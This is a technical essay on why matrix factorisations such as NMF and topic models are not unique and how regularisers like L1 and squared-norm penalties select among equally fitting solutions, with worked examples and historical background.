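# Non-identifiability in matrix factorisation and the role of regularisers in interpretable decompositions

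## Matrix factorisation and what identifiability means

Matrix factorisation methods explain a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables, one holding a set of parts and the other holding the amount of each part in each data point. Psychologists have used such methods to look for the mental abilities behind test scores, chemists to work out which substances a mixture contains, and computer scientists to find the topics of a collection of texts. In all these fields, many different pairs of smaller tables usually fit the data equally well, and the pairs can suggest quite different accounts of what the data contain. Researchers then need a criterion besides fit to choose among them. This may be a constraint, such as a ban on negative numbers, or a regulariser, which is a term added to the fit objective that favours some pairs over others.

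### Documents as mixtures of topics

Take a collection of news articles. Count how often each word occurs in each article, and enter the counts in a matrix X with one row per word and one column per article. Word order plays no role. Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, uses this case to introduce the model, which approximates X by a product:

X ≈ WH

The matrix W has one row per word and r columns. Each column is a topic, which is a list of words with weights. The matrix H has r rows and one column per article. Each column lists how much of every topic goes into that article. An article's word counts are therefore a weighted sum of topics. With 10,000 words, 2,000 articles and five topics, X has 20 million entries, while W and H together have 60,000.

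The number r is the rank of the factorisation. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent, and the product WH has rank at most r. The analyst has to choose r, which Gillis calls tricky. People try several values and keep the most useful one, look at how quickly the singular values of X decrease, or ask an expert how many parts to expect.

The usual measure of fit is the sum of squared differences between the entries of X and those of WH. If W and H can take any values, the singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra routine, quickly finds a best-fitting product. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is more natural for word counts because it allows no negative entries in W or H, so a topic cannot contain a negative amount of a word, nor an article a negative amount of a topic.

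### Why fit alone never settles the factors

Let Q be any r × r matrix that has an inverse, Q⁻¹. Then

WH = W(QQ⁻¹)H = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H).

For any invertible matrix Q, the pair WQ and Q⁻¹H has the same product as W and H, so it fits equally well by any measure that depends only on the product. The columns of WQ are blends of the old topics, and Q⁻¹H gives each article's weights on those blends. Since there are infinitely many invertible matrices Q, an unconstrained factorisation is never unique.

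Some choices of Q are harmless because they leave each topic with the same words in the same proportions. Q can reorder the topics, or it can rescale them, for example by doubling the weights in a topic and halving the amounts of that topic in every article. Where negative values are allowed, it can also flip the sign of both. These trivial ambiguities account for only a small part of the freedom in Q. Q has r² entries and rescaling uses up r of them, which leaves r² − r ways to blend the topics, or twenty if there are five topics. The problem disappears only at rank one, where Q is a single number, as Qi and van der Heijden (2025) point out in *A review of NMF, PLSA, LBA, EMA, and LCA*, and can only rescale.

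Non-negativity rules out every Q for which WQ or Q⁻¹H has a negative entry. A small example from Gillis demonstrates that this may not be enough. Read as word counts, it has three words and four documents:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 | Document 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Word b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Word c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose there are three topics, each with two words: b and c; a and c; a and b. Documents 1 to 3 are each about a single topic, and document 4 contains half a unit of each topic. If each topic instead has one word, documents 1 to 3 each mix two topics, and document 4 contains a full unit of all three. Both factorisations reproduce the table exactly without negative numbers. The matrix Q that converts the first into the second is the inverse of the first W. An analyst cannot tell from the counts whether document 1 has one topic or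 two.

The feasible set is the set of all factor pairs that satisfy the constraints and fit the data equally well. In this example, at least two of these pairs differ by more than a trivial ambiguity.

### The definition of identifiability

A factorisation is identifiable if the data and the stated criterion determine it up to the trivial ambiguities. The formal version in Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, starts from the supposition that true factors W₀ and H₀ generated the data, so that X = W₀H₀. It then takes a criterion for choosing factors, for instance "minimise the squared error with no negative entries", and some condition that W₀ and H₀ satisfy. The model is identifiable under that condition if every optimal solution W\*, H\* of the criterion has the form

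W\* = W₀ΠD and H\* = D⁻¹ΠᵀH₀,

where Π is a permutation matrix, which reorders the topics, and D is an invertible diagonal matrix, which rescales them. Any optimal solution then consists of the true factors, perhaps in another order and on another scale.

This definition includes the criterion, whereas mathematicians commonly treat identifiability as a property of the model alone. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, remark that NMF can be identifiable under one criterion but not under another, even when the same factors generated the data. Changing the penalty can therefore make an unidentifiable problem identifiable without new measurements.

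The condition concerns W₀ and H₀, which nobody has observed. A condition on X itself would be easier to check, as the 2018 review acknowledges, but the review considers such conditions very hard to obtain in general. An analyst who relies on an identifiability theorem therefore usually has to assume that the factors they are trying to find satisfy its condition.

### Uniqueness, recovery and computation

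Qi and van der Heijden equate identifiability with the question of whether the factors are the only interpretation of the data. In practice, people who ask this may mean any of three things.

The first is uniqueness, which means that the criterion has only one best solution, up to the trivial ambiguities. Whether this holds depends only on X and the criterion, so checking it requires no assumptions about where the data came from.

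Recovery requires the best solution to be the pair that generated the data, and a criterion can have a unique best solution that is wrong. For example, principal component analysis (PCA), which applies the singular value decomposition to centred data, requires the components to be uncorrelated and ranks them by the variance they account for. This determines them up to sign as long as no two singular values are equal. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) shows that, in a broad class of factor models, these components are the true factors, centred and rescaled, and then rotated by a matrix unrelated to what the factors mean. Analysts who run PCA on the same table therefore get the same components, but those components are blends of the true factors. If writers do not compose articles by adding topics together, there is no true W₀ to recover,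 and a unique solution is only a description of the data.

Repeated runs of an algorithm may also fail to reach the best solution. NMF is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Most practical algorithms start from some initial W and H, then alternate between improving W with H fixed and improving H with W fixed. Each step is an easy problem, unlike optimising W and H together. Gillis notes that such methods may be guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, where the conditions for a minimum hold locally, and that the popular "multiplicative update" rule lacks even that guarantee in its basic form. Two runs from different starting points can therefore return different topics even when the criterion has a single best solution.

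Runs can also agree when the factorisation is not unique. Paatero, Hopke and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding and controlling rotations in factor analytic models*, describe a widely used program, PMF2, that keeps entries non-negative with logarithmic penalties. These push every entry away from zero, so the program tends towards a solution in the middle of the range of possible ones. Repeated runs could land near that solution even though others in the range fit the data just as well. Agreement between runs is therefore evidence about the program and its settings, and becomes evidence about the data only once someone has dealt with uniqueness.

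A person who reads the top words in a column of W and labels it "school shootings" is assuming, usually without noticing, that the algorithm found the criterion's only best solution and that this solution is the one that generated the articles. If the criterion has other best solutions, the same articles also support a different set of labels. If the only best solution is not the one that generated the articles, the label describes a product of the criterion. If the algorithm stopped before reaching the best solution, the label describes the result of one run.

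The 2018 review by Fu and colleagues compares two methods on 1,683 real news articles. AnchorFree, which is guaranteed to be identifiable under mild conditions, found five topics that were easy to tell apart: the White House scandal of 1998, a strike at General Motors, the space shuttle Columbia, a basketball final and a school shooting in Arkansas. Fu and colleagues know of no such guarantee for the other method, a classic topic model called latent Dirichlet allocation. It spread words about the scandal across several topics, and one of its columns had "school", "gm" and "arkansas" near the top. A solution of the form W₀Q would look like this. However, the comparison cannot prove that the missing guarantee caused the mixing, because the two methods also differ in their models and algorithms, and a poor local solution would look much the same.

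### Early history

The problem predates computers. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single common factor, general intelligence, lay behind people's scores on mental tests. Louis Leon Thurstone extended the method to several factors. In *The Vectors of Mind*, his presidential address to the American Psychological Association, Thurstone (1934) described a study in which 1,300 raters each marked which of sixty adjectives, or their synonyms, they would use to describe a person they knew well. Five factors were enough to account for the correlations among the adjectives, but he could not say what the factors were. He pictured each adjective as a point on a sphere, with the angles between points representing correlations, and observed that rotating the coordinate axes changes none of the angles. The data fix the number of factors "without thereby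 determining just what the factors are". In the notation above, changing Q changes the columns of W but not the rank of WH. Thurstone turned to clusters of adjectives, such as friendly, congenial, broad-minded, generous and cheerful, because rotating the axes does not change the relations between clusters.

In books of 1935 and 1947, Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that gives the factor matrix the most zeros, a pattern he called simple structure. Rohe and Zeng recount that statisticians responded with a "storm of protest" and that Thurstone himself was uneasy. He wrote that the necessary and sufficient conditions for a unique simple structure still needed investigation, and meanwhile offered five criteria that he thought were probably sufficient. T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin stated the objection precisely in 1956 when they wrote that all rotations fit equally well if the factors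 follow a Gaussian distribution. Two years later Henry Kaiser published varimax, which automates the search for a rotation. It maximises the variance of the squared entries within each column, and so favours columns with a few large entries and many near zero. Varimax became the most popular rotation method, but textbooks continued to repeat the objection. Gorsuch, in *Basic factor models*, calls the choice of simple structure "mathematically arbitrary".

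Rohe and Zeng disagree, basing their argument on James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. If independent factors have any other distribution, the data therefore contain information about the factors' axes. Rohe and Zeng prove that, for factors with heavier tails than the Gaussian, PCA followed by varimax recovers the true factors up to order and sign as the data grow, given some further technical conditions. Any factor that is exactly zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has such tails if its first four moments are finite, so Thurstone's preference for zeros had a statistical basis he did not know of. However, the proof requires the factors to be independent, and in the original application Thurstone expected the factors, mental abilities, to be positively correlated.

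Chemists arrived at the same algebra through spectroscopy. A spectrometer that follows a reaction produces a table of light absorption by wavelength and time. This table should be the product of the pure substances' spectra and their concentrations, none of which can be negative. *Multivariate Curve Resolution* (de Juan and Tauler, 2021) dates the field to a 1971 paper by Lawton and Sylvestre. Chemists in this field call the freedom in Q rotational ambiguity. According to Sawall, Schmode and colleagues, in most cases the measurements do not determine the pure spectra, leaving a continuum of possible factors.

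NMF in its present form goes back to *Positive matrix factorization* (1994), in which Paatero and Tapper weighted each entry of the table by its measurement error and required both factors to be non-negative. They contrasted their method with PCA followed by rotation, where often no rotation removes all the negative entries. Fu and colleagues, in the 2018 review, also credit the 1994 paper with the conjecture that the method is effective because its factorisation is unique under realistic conditions. In *Source identification of bulk wet deposition in Finland by positive matrix factorization* (1995), Järvinen, Anttila and colleagues, including Paatero and Tapper, analysed 18 years of deposition chemistry from 15 places and claimed "almost no rotational ambiguity". In 2002, however, Paatero and colleagues wrote that non-negativity is generally insufficient to remove the ambiguity. They showed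 that a range of source profiles could reproduce simulated iron and silicon measurements from mixtures of soil and basalt. They saw no basis for calling one solution the best without outside information about the sources.

NMF became famous after Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to photographs of faces in 1999. Each column of X was one image, and the columns of W looked like parts of faces. Gillis shows such a decomposition of 2,429 small images into 49 parts, including eyes, noses, moustaches and lips. He argues that non-negative parts can only add, never cancel, and that a few parts have to reconstruct many faces, so each part should be a local feature that many faces share. This makes it plausible that the parts will be local, but it does not show that another set of local parts would fit worse, and their resemblance to facial features is weak evidence that they are unique. *When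 Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004) gave conditions under which the parts are unique and correct.

When a neural network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. The activations from one layer over many inputs form a matrix X, with one row per unit and one column per input. Researchers now factorise such matrices, chiefly with sparse autoencoders, hoping that the columns of W will be the concepts the network uses. The identity WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H) holds for these factorisations just as it does when the columns of X are articles, spectra or faces.

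## Why the likelihood leaves many non-negative factorisations

Squared error is a poor measure of fit for small word counts. A statistician would normally start from a probability model and look for the W and H that maximise the likelihood, the probability of the observed table under that model. A better model can improve the estimate of the product WH, but it does not help to separate W from H.

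### Three likelihoods and one product

Write mᵢⱼ for the entry of WH in row i and column j, the number of times the model expects word i in document j. Brie, Gillis and Moussaoui, in *Non-negative matrix factorization*, derive the usual losses from two kinds of noise. If each count xᵢⱼ equals mᵢⱼ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², the negative log-likelihood is

(1/2σ²) Σᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ − mᵢⱼ)² + constant,

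so the most likely factors are those with the smallest squared error. If each count instead follows a Poisson distribution with mean mᵢⱼ, the negative log-likelihood is

Σᵢⱼ (mᵢⱼ − xᵢⱼ log mᵢⱼ) + constant.

Apart from a constant, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σᵢⱼ (xᵢⱼ log(xᵢⱼ/mᵢⱼ) − xᵢⱼ + mᵢⱼ), which is zero when the model reproduces every count and positive otherwise.

Topic models use a multinomial distribution. They take the length of each document as given and draw its words one at a time, choosing word i in document j with probability πᵢⱼ. These probabilities are the entries of WH when each column of W and each column of H sums to one. The negative log-likelihood is

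−Σᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ + constant.

In *Non-negative Matrix Factorization Algorithms Generally Improve Topic Model Fits*, Carbonetto, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) write that most topic models, including latent Dirichlet allocation, start from the multinomial distribution. They also prove that the Poisson likelihood is the multinomial likelihood multiplied by a term for document lengths. An analyst can therefore fit the Poisson version, which is easier to compute, and rescale the result into a best-fitting topic model.

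In all three formulas, W and H appear only through mᵢⱼ or πᵢⱼ, so pairs with the same product have the same likelihood. This holds even when the best available WH does not fit the real table exactly, because every other non-negative pair with that product has the same error.

The same problem arises in other fields. Qi and van der Heijden show that latent budget analysis in social science, end-member analysis in geology and probabilistic latent semantic analysis in computer science are all the same model, NMF with sums fixed at one. They prove that its solution is unique if and only if the NMF solution is. Fixing the sums prevents rescaling the parts but still allows blending them. Adams (2016), in *Stochastic Matrix Factorization*, adds that fixing the sums in both factors narrows the choice no further than fixing them in one. Social scientists have long recognised the ambiguity in latent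 budgets, but Qi and van der Heijden find that researchers writing about latent semantic analysis do not always acknowledge it.

### Two words in three documents

A table with two words is small enough to show every solution. Suppose "goal" and "vote" occur in three documents as follows:

| | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| vote | 5 | 4 | 7 |

The share of "goal" is 7/12 in document 1, 1/2 in document 2 and 5/12 in document 3. Suppose there are two topics. Topic 1 produces "goal" with probability a and "vote" with probability 1 − a, while topic 2 produces "goal" with probability b. Call the topic with more "goal" topic 1, so that a is greater than b. If a document has weight h on topic 1 and 1 − h on topic 2, its share p of "goal" is

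p = ha + (1 − h)b, which gives h = (p − b)/(a − b).

The weight h lies between 0 and 1 exactly when p lies between b and a. This has to hold for all three documents, so a must be at least 7/12 and b at most 5/12. Because a and b are probabilities, a cannot exceed 1 and b cannot fall below 0. Any a from 7/12 to 1 combined with any b from 0 to 5/12 reproduces the table exactly, so the feasible set is a rectangle in the plane of a and b.

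Three points in it give the following weights on topic 1:

| a, b | Document 1 | Document 2 | Document 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 7/12 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 7/12, 5/12 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

At (1, 0), each topic contains a single word. A reader would call the topics "sport" and "politics" and conclude that all three documents mix them almost evenly. At (7/12, 5/12), both topics contain both words in similar proportions, and documents 1 and 3 each consist of a single topic. The reader would conclude that the collection has two kinds of document and that only document 2 is a mixture. At (3/4, 1/4), each topic gives one word more weight, and document 1 is two-thirds topic 1.

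These three points are symmetric, so they understate the ambiguity. At (1, 5/12), topic 1 contains only the word "goal", and document 1 has a weight of only 2/7 on it. Document 1 can therefore belong mostly to topic 1, entirely to topic 1 or mostly to topic 2. The weight of document 2 on topic 1 is constant in the table, but it can be anything from 1/7 to 6/7.

Making the documents a hundred times longer, with the same proportions, would fix the three shares very precisely but leave the rectangle unchanged. A new kind of document could shrink it. For example, if a fourth document contained "goal" nine times and "vote" once, a would have to be at least 9/10. More data therefore narrows down the factors only if it includes documents more extreme than the existing ones, as large samples often do.

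Adams expresses the limits for any two-topic model as ratios. At (1, 0), document 1 has weights 7/12 and 5/12. The ratio of the second to the first is 5/7, the lowest among the three documents, so the analyst can add at most 5/7 of a unit of topic 2 to each unit of topic 1. The resulting blend contains "goal" and "vote" in the ratio 7 to 5, which gives the limit a = 7/12. Documents dominated by one topic allow little such blending. Words that belong almost entirely to one topic limit the opposite change, subtracting some of one topic from the other to make it purer.

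An added penalty can select one point of the rectangle. A penalty that favours topics close together selects (7/12, 5/12), and one that favours zeros in W selects (1, 0). Both points fit the counts equally well.

### A simplex between the data and the boundary

The example has a geometric form that extends to any number of parts. Each document is a point on a line from 0 to 1, positioned by its share of "goal". The documents occupy the segment from 5/12 to 7/12. The two topics are the endpoints of another segment, which must contain all the documents and stay between 0 and 1.

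If there are three words and each document is rescaled so that its word shares sum to one, each document is a point in a triangle whose corners represent documents that use only one word. Three topics form a smaller triangle inside it, which must contain every document because a document is an average of topics with non-negative weights. In general, r parts form a simplex (a segment for two parts, a triangle for three, a tetrahedron for four) that must enclose the data without leaving the non-negative region. When there are more words than topics and the table has rank r, only the slice of that region that contains the data is relevant.

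The room between the inner and outer shapes determines how much the factorisation can vary. Brie and colleagues illustrate this with a four-by-four table whose entries are (1 + s)/4 or (1 − s)/4. Geometrically, the data form a square inside a larger square, with sides s times as long. Each triangle that fits between the squares gives a different exact factorisation with three parts. Infinitely many triangles fit if s is positive but below √2 − 1, about 0.41, and eight fit at exactly √2 − 1. Above that value none fits, so an exact factorisation needs four parts although the table has rank three.

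The case with eight solutions shows that a feasible set need not be a continuous range. An analyst who slightly adjusted one of these factorisations would find that every change worsened the fit, and might wrongly conclude that the factorisation was unique.

### How chemists compute the whole feasible set

Chemists have often preferred to compute all the possible factors before choosing among them. Neymeyr and Sawall, in *On the Set of Solutions of the Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Problem*, explain the method for mathematicians. With wavelengths as the rows of X, the columns of W are spectra. The singular value decomposition writes the table as X = UΣVᵀ, keeping only the first r singular values. When X has rank r, every exact factorisation into r parts has the form

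W = UT and H = T⁻¹ΣVᵀ

for some invertible r × r matrix T. Each column of T describes one spectrum. Since the scale of a spectrum is arbitrary, the first entry of its column can be set to 1, and the other r − 1 entries become its coordinates. A possible spectrum of a mixture of three substances is then a point in a plane, however many wavelengths the instrument recorded.

The nested shapes are two polygons in that plane. The outer one contains all the points whose spectra have no negative entries, and the inner one is the convex hull of the data. Neymeyr and Sawall prove that a point is feasible if and only if it is a corner of a triangle that lies inside the outer polygon and contains the inner one. For r substances, the triangle becomes a simplex with r corners.

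Their algorithm, polygon inflation, starts from a single ordinary NMF. It moves outwards from one of its spectra until it finds three points on the boundary of the feasible region. It joins these into a triangle, then pushes the middle of each side out to the boundary to create new corners, and repeats this until the polygon hardly grows. To test whether a point is feasible, it fixes one spectrum there and searches for two others that keep both factors non-negative, with a small tolerance for noise. If the region surrounds a hole, a variant of the algorithm computes the inner and outer boundaries.

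Lawton and Sylvestre solved the case of two substances in 1971, and Borgen and Kowalski extended the geometry to three in 1985. Numerical methods for three and four substances came later. Laursen and Hobolth's *A sampling algorithm to compute the set of feasible solutions* (2022), cited in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022), handles any rank.

Neymeyr and Sawall tested the approach on a simulated reaction in which substance A turns into B and B into C. They kept the concentrations fixed and progressively widened the peaks in the three spectra. With narrow peaks, which barely overlap, the feasible set consisted of three regions almost as small as points, so the factorisation was nearly unique. As the peaks widened, the regions became large and eventually merged into one. The data contained no noise, so the ambiguity came entirely from the overlap. The true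 spectra always lay in the feasible set, but a chemist would need other knowledge to pick them out, for example that a concentration should rise and fall only once.

### Factorisations that no matrix Q connects

The chemists' calculation assumes that the number of parts equals the rank of the table. All exact factorisations then lie in the same subspace, and an r × r matrix Q converts any one into any other. Pan and Doshi-Velez (2016), in *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations*, point out that this assumption does not always hold. A table may need more non-negative parts than its rank, as the nested squares do when s is large. Two exact factorisations can then span different subspaces, even if each is the only exact factorisation in its subspace. A table can also have both kinds of ambiguity at once, within a subspace and between subspaces.

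Swimmer, a standard set of 256 test images, has many non-negative factorisations. Each image shows a figure with a body and four limbs, and each limb takes one of four positions. The natural parts are the sixteen limb positions, but the body appears in every image, so a factorisation into sixteen parts must include it in some of them. It can add the body to all four positions of the left arm, do the same with a leg, or divide the body's brightness among the limbs. All these choices reproduce the images exactly, but the factorisation is unique if the body is removed from the images.

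A smaller example from the same paper amounts to a figure with two limbs, three positions per limb and one body pixel that is always lit. Each position of the first limb can carry 1 − t of the body's brightness, and each position of the second limb can carry t, for any t from 0 to 1. Every image uses one position of each limb, so the body always has brightness (1 − t) + t = 1. Changing t alters W but not H. No 6 × 6 matrix Q can convert one version of W into another, because the six rows for the limb pixels are the same in both, so Q would have to be the identity.

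For these tables, a search over Q would find no alternative factors, so the factors would appear unique. This has limited practical importance because an analyst would normally remove a pixel or word that never varies. Pan and Doshi-Velez also restrict their characterisation to exact factorisations, although they expect the exact solutions to determine the shape of the set of approximate ones.

### Dutch time budgets

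Qi and van der Heijden compare three of the equivalent models on survey data. Dutch respondents kept diaries of how they spent a week in 1975, 1980 and 1985. The table gives the minutes that thirty groups of respondents, defined by sex, age and year, spent on eighteen activities. Each part in these models is a typical time budget.

Latent budget analysis, end-member analysis and NMF gave similar results when each used three parts. In the NMF version, domestic work takes up 14.7% of the week in the first part, against 7.8% for the whole sample, while paid work and education take up almost none. Paid work takes up 21.8% of the week in the second part, and education takes up 16.9% in the third. Women over 24 and men over 65 have most of their weight on the first part, men aged 25 to 64 on the second, and people under 25 on the third. The weights from the three methods differ by at most about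 0.07.

This agreement does not by itself confirm the three budgets, because Qi and van der Heijden set up each method to make the parts as similar as possible. In the two-word example, that means choosing (7/12, 5/12). For this table, they did not compute the solution with parts as different as possible.

The published figures allow other solutions. For example, we can subtract a tenth of the domestic-work part from the paid-work part and divide the result by 0.9, so that it again describes a whole week. Apart from rounding, no entry becomes negative. The new part has 24.2% paid work and only about 0.3% domestic work, down from 1.7%. To keep the product unchanged, we move a tenth of each group's weight on the old paid-work part to the domestic-work part. For men aged 25 to 34 in 1975, the weight on paid work falls from 0.954 to 0.859, and the weight on domestic work rises from zero to 0.095.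 In the first version, the little housework they do is part of a working man's routine, while in the second they have a small share of the routine typical of older women. The fitted minutes are identical, so they give no basis for choosing between the two descriptions.

### Exact ties and local optima

Different runs of an NMF program can also disagree because the objective is not convex in W and H together. In the two-word example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the same solution with the topics in a different order, and both fit perfectly. Halfway between them, both topics use the two words equally often, so the model predicts a share of 1/2 for "goal" in every document and fits worse than at either end. This cannot happen with a convex objective. An algorithm that only moves to a better fit may therefore stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the fit although a better solution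 exists elsewhere.

A local optimum has a lower likelihood than the best solution, so analysts usually deal with local optima by running the program from many starting points and keeping the result that fits best. This doesn't help them choose among the members of a feasible set, which all have the same likelihood.

Slow convergence can resemble either problem. Carbonetto and colleagues fitted three topics to gene activity in 41 samples of human cells exposed to ethanol, retinoic acid, a growth factor, or the last two together. They ran two algorithms for 200 rounds each from the same starting point. Coordinate descent, which adjusts one entry at a time, came within 0.079 log-likelihood units of the best solution. Expectation maximisation, which is closely related to the multiplicative update, was still more than 150,000 units away and gave topics that matched the exposures less well. It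 reached the same solution as coordinate descent after many more rounds, so its earlier result was not the local optimum it had appeared to be.

Comparing the likelihoods and products of two runs usually shows which problem is present. If the runs have the same product WH but their factors differ by more than order or scale, they are exact ties. If one run has a lower likelihood, it has either stopped at a local optimum or not finished, and running it for longer may show which. If the likelihoods are equal but the products differ, the data do not determine even the product.

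Neymeyr and Sawall ran four NMF algorithms on the simulated reaction with medium-width peaks, starting each 200 times from random values. The solutions were scattered over the feasible regions, in a different pattern for each algorithm. A few from the multiplicative update fell outside because they were too inaccurate. The rest fitted the table almost perfectly and were effectively tied, so picking the one with the smallest error would have meant choosing by rounding error and by when each run stopped.

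## How an added penalty selects one factorisation

Neymeyr and Sawall's runs scattered over the feasible set because nothing in the objective separated one exact factorisation from another. A penalty supplies the missing difference. The analyst chooses a function R(W, H) that is small for the kind of factors they want, and minimises

F(WH) + λR(W, H),

where F is the misfit and the positive number λ sets the strength of the penalty. All pairs in the feasible set have the same F, so R alone ranks them, however small λ is.

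### Small and large penalties

Let F₀ be the best possible misfit, and R₀ the smallest penalty among the pairs that achieve it. A pair that minimises the whole sum must score no worse than this one, so

F + λR ≤ F₀ + λR₀.

Since F cannot be below F₀, R cannot be above R₀. If R is never negative, F can exceed F₀ by at most λR₀, so a larger λ allows a larger loss of fit. As λ shrinks to zero, this loss disappears and the solution approaches a member of the feasible set with the smallest penalty, as long as R is continuous and the factors stay bounded.

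In the two-word example, a and b are the probabilities of "goal" in topics 1 and 2, and any a from 7/12 to 1 with any b from 0 to 5/12 fits the table exactly. One possible penalty is the overlap of the topics, ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which is the product of the two topics' probabilities for each word, summed over both words. Another is the impurity of the documents, the sum of h(1 − h) over the three documents, where h is a document's weight on topic 1. Each document adds between 0, if it has a single topic, and 1/4, if it mixes the two evenly.

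| a, b | Overlap of topics | Impurity of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 3/4, 1/4 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| 7/12, 5/12 | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The overlap is zero only at (1, 0), so a penalty on it selects the topics with one word each. Within the rectangle, the impurity is lowest at (7/12, 5/12), where documents 1 and 3 are pure.

The two penalties have different effects as λ grows. The point (1, 0) has a perfect fit and no overlap, so no other point scores better at any λ. At (7/12, 5/12), document 2 is still an even mixture and incurs a penalty of λ/4. Assigning document 2 entirely to topic 2, along with document 3, removes this penalty. The best topic 2 then contains "goal" with probability 9/20, so the model predicts 45% for both documents, although the true shares are 50% and 42%. This lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.067, so the poorer fit scores better overall once λ exceeds about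 0.27. Above that value, the penalty worsens the fit and also brings back a tie, because assigning document 2 entirely to topic 1 scores exactly the same.

### Penalties as priors

Bayesian statisticians reach the same objective from a different starting point. They describe what they expect of W and H before seeing the table by a probability distribution, the prior. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the factors given the table is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The most probable factors therefore minimise

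−log likelihood − log prior.

If F is the negative log-likelihood, adding λR means assuming a prior proportional to exp(−λR), provided that this function has a finite integral. A penalty of λw² on an entry w corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2λ), and a penalty of λ|w| corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero.

The influence of a prior normally fades as data accumulate, because the likelihood becomes steeper. But tied factorisations always have equal likelihoods, so longer documents with the same proportions would leave the odds between (1, 0) and (7/12, 5/12) exactly at the prior odds. Reporting only the most probable pair hides this, whereas the full posterior would remain spread over the rectangle in the shape the prior gave it.

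### Squared penalties and rotations

The squared norm of a matrix, ‖W‖², is the sum of its squared entries. Adding λ(‖W‖² + ‖H‖²) to the misfit is a common way to keep factors small, and it removes part of the freedom in Q. The two norms after a change of factors are

‖WQ‖² = tr(WᵀW QQᵀ) and ‖Q⁻¹H‖² = tr(HHᵀ (QQᵀ)⁻¹),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Both depend on Q only through QQᵀ. When W and H have full rank, a single QQᵀ minimises their sum. Multiplying Q on the right by any rotation leaves QQᵀ unchanged, so every rotation of the best factors is equally good. With five topics, Q has 25 free entries. The penalty fixes the 15 that determine the symmetric matrix QQᵀ, and a ten-dimensional family of rotations remains. Non-negativity may rule out many of these, but the penalty does not.

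Giving each part its own weight in the penalty removes the freedom to rotate the factors. Suppose the penalty is Σₖ cₖ(‖wₖ‖² + ‖hₖ‖²), where wₖ is column k of W, hₖ is row k of H, and the weights cₖ are all positive and different. If negative entries are allowed and no two of the table's singular values are equal, the exact factorisation with the lowest penalty is unique up to sign. The part with the smallest weight takes the largest singular value, the part with the next smallest weight takes the second largest, and so on. The parts are then the singular vectors of the table. Applied to centred data, this gives the components of PCA. Rohe and Zeng showed that these components are blends of the true factors in a broad class of models, so the unique factorisation selected by unequal weights is not necessarily the right one.

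### Why absolute values favour the axes

An L1 penalty sums absolute values instead of squares. Take two data points with codes (1, 0) and (0, 1), so that each uses one part. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the codes into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The sum of squares stays at 2, but the sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83. For a rotation by any angle θ, the sum of absolute values is 2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which equals 2 only at multiples of 90 degrees. Those rotations only reorder the parts or flip their signs.

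The L1 penalty selects the axes on which the codes have many zeros, if such axes exist. The absolute values in the codes (1, 1) and (1, −1) sum to 4, and rotating the codes by 45 degrees reduces the sum to 2.83. If the codes are spread evenly around a circle, every rotation gives the same total and the penalty selects nothing. The same is true of Gaussian codes with equal variances, for which Anderson and Rubin found that all rotations fit equally well.

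| Penalty | Remaining choice among exact fits, with negative values allowed |
|---|---|
| Equal squared norms on W and H | All rotations |
| Squared norms with a different weight for each part | Signs, if the singular values differ |
| L1 on H, with columns of W at unit length | Order and signs, if the codes are sparse enough on one set of axes |

Other penalties depend on all the parts together. For example, *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* (Vu Thanh, 2024) studies penalties on the volume the parts span.

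### Fixing the scale

A penalty on H alone cannot determine which parts to choose. Multiplying W by 100 and dividing H by 100 leaves the product unchanged but reduces the L1 penalty on H to a hundredth of its value. Repeating this brings the penalty as close to zero as one likes, so no best solution exists.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) compares three remedies for the kind of objective used in sparse autoencoders. The analyst can hold every column of W at unit length, multiply each part's L1 penalty by the length of its column, or penalise the square of each part's L1 norm plus the square of its column's length. Dorrell shows that all three have the same solutions up to scaling. To see why for the third, let u be the length of a column and v the total of its amounts. Rescaling can change u and v but not uv, and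 the smallest value of u² + v² for a given product is 2uv. Minimising over scale therefore leaves a penalty on uv, as in the other two versions.

The norm used to scale the topics also matters. In the two-word example, let the columns of X be the word shares of the three documents. If the probabilities in each topic sum to one, so do the weights in each document. The L1 penalty on H is then 3 at every point of the rectangle, so it cannot select a factorisation. If each topic instead has unit Euclidean length, the weights change to compensate. The penalty is still 3 at (1, 0), but it falls to 2.37 at (3/4, 1/4) and reaches its minimum of 2.15 at (7/12, 5/12). An analyst who treats the normalisation as a technicality may not notice that it affects which topics the penalty selects.

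### Additive regularisation of topic models

Topic models use probabilities that sum to one, so an L1 penalty has no effect on them. In *Additive regularization of topic models*, Vorontsov and Potapenko (2014) propose ARTM, a framework that allows almost any other penalty. Their inspiration is Andrey Tikhonov's method for ill-posed problems, which include problems with more than one solution.

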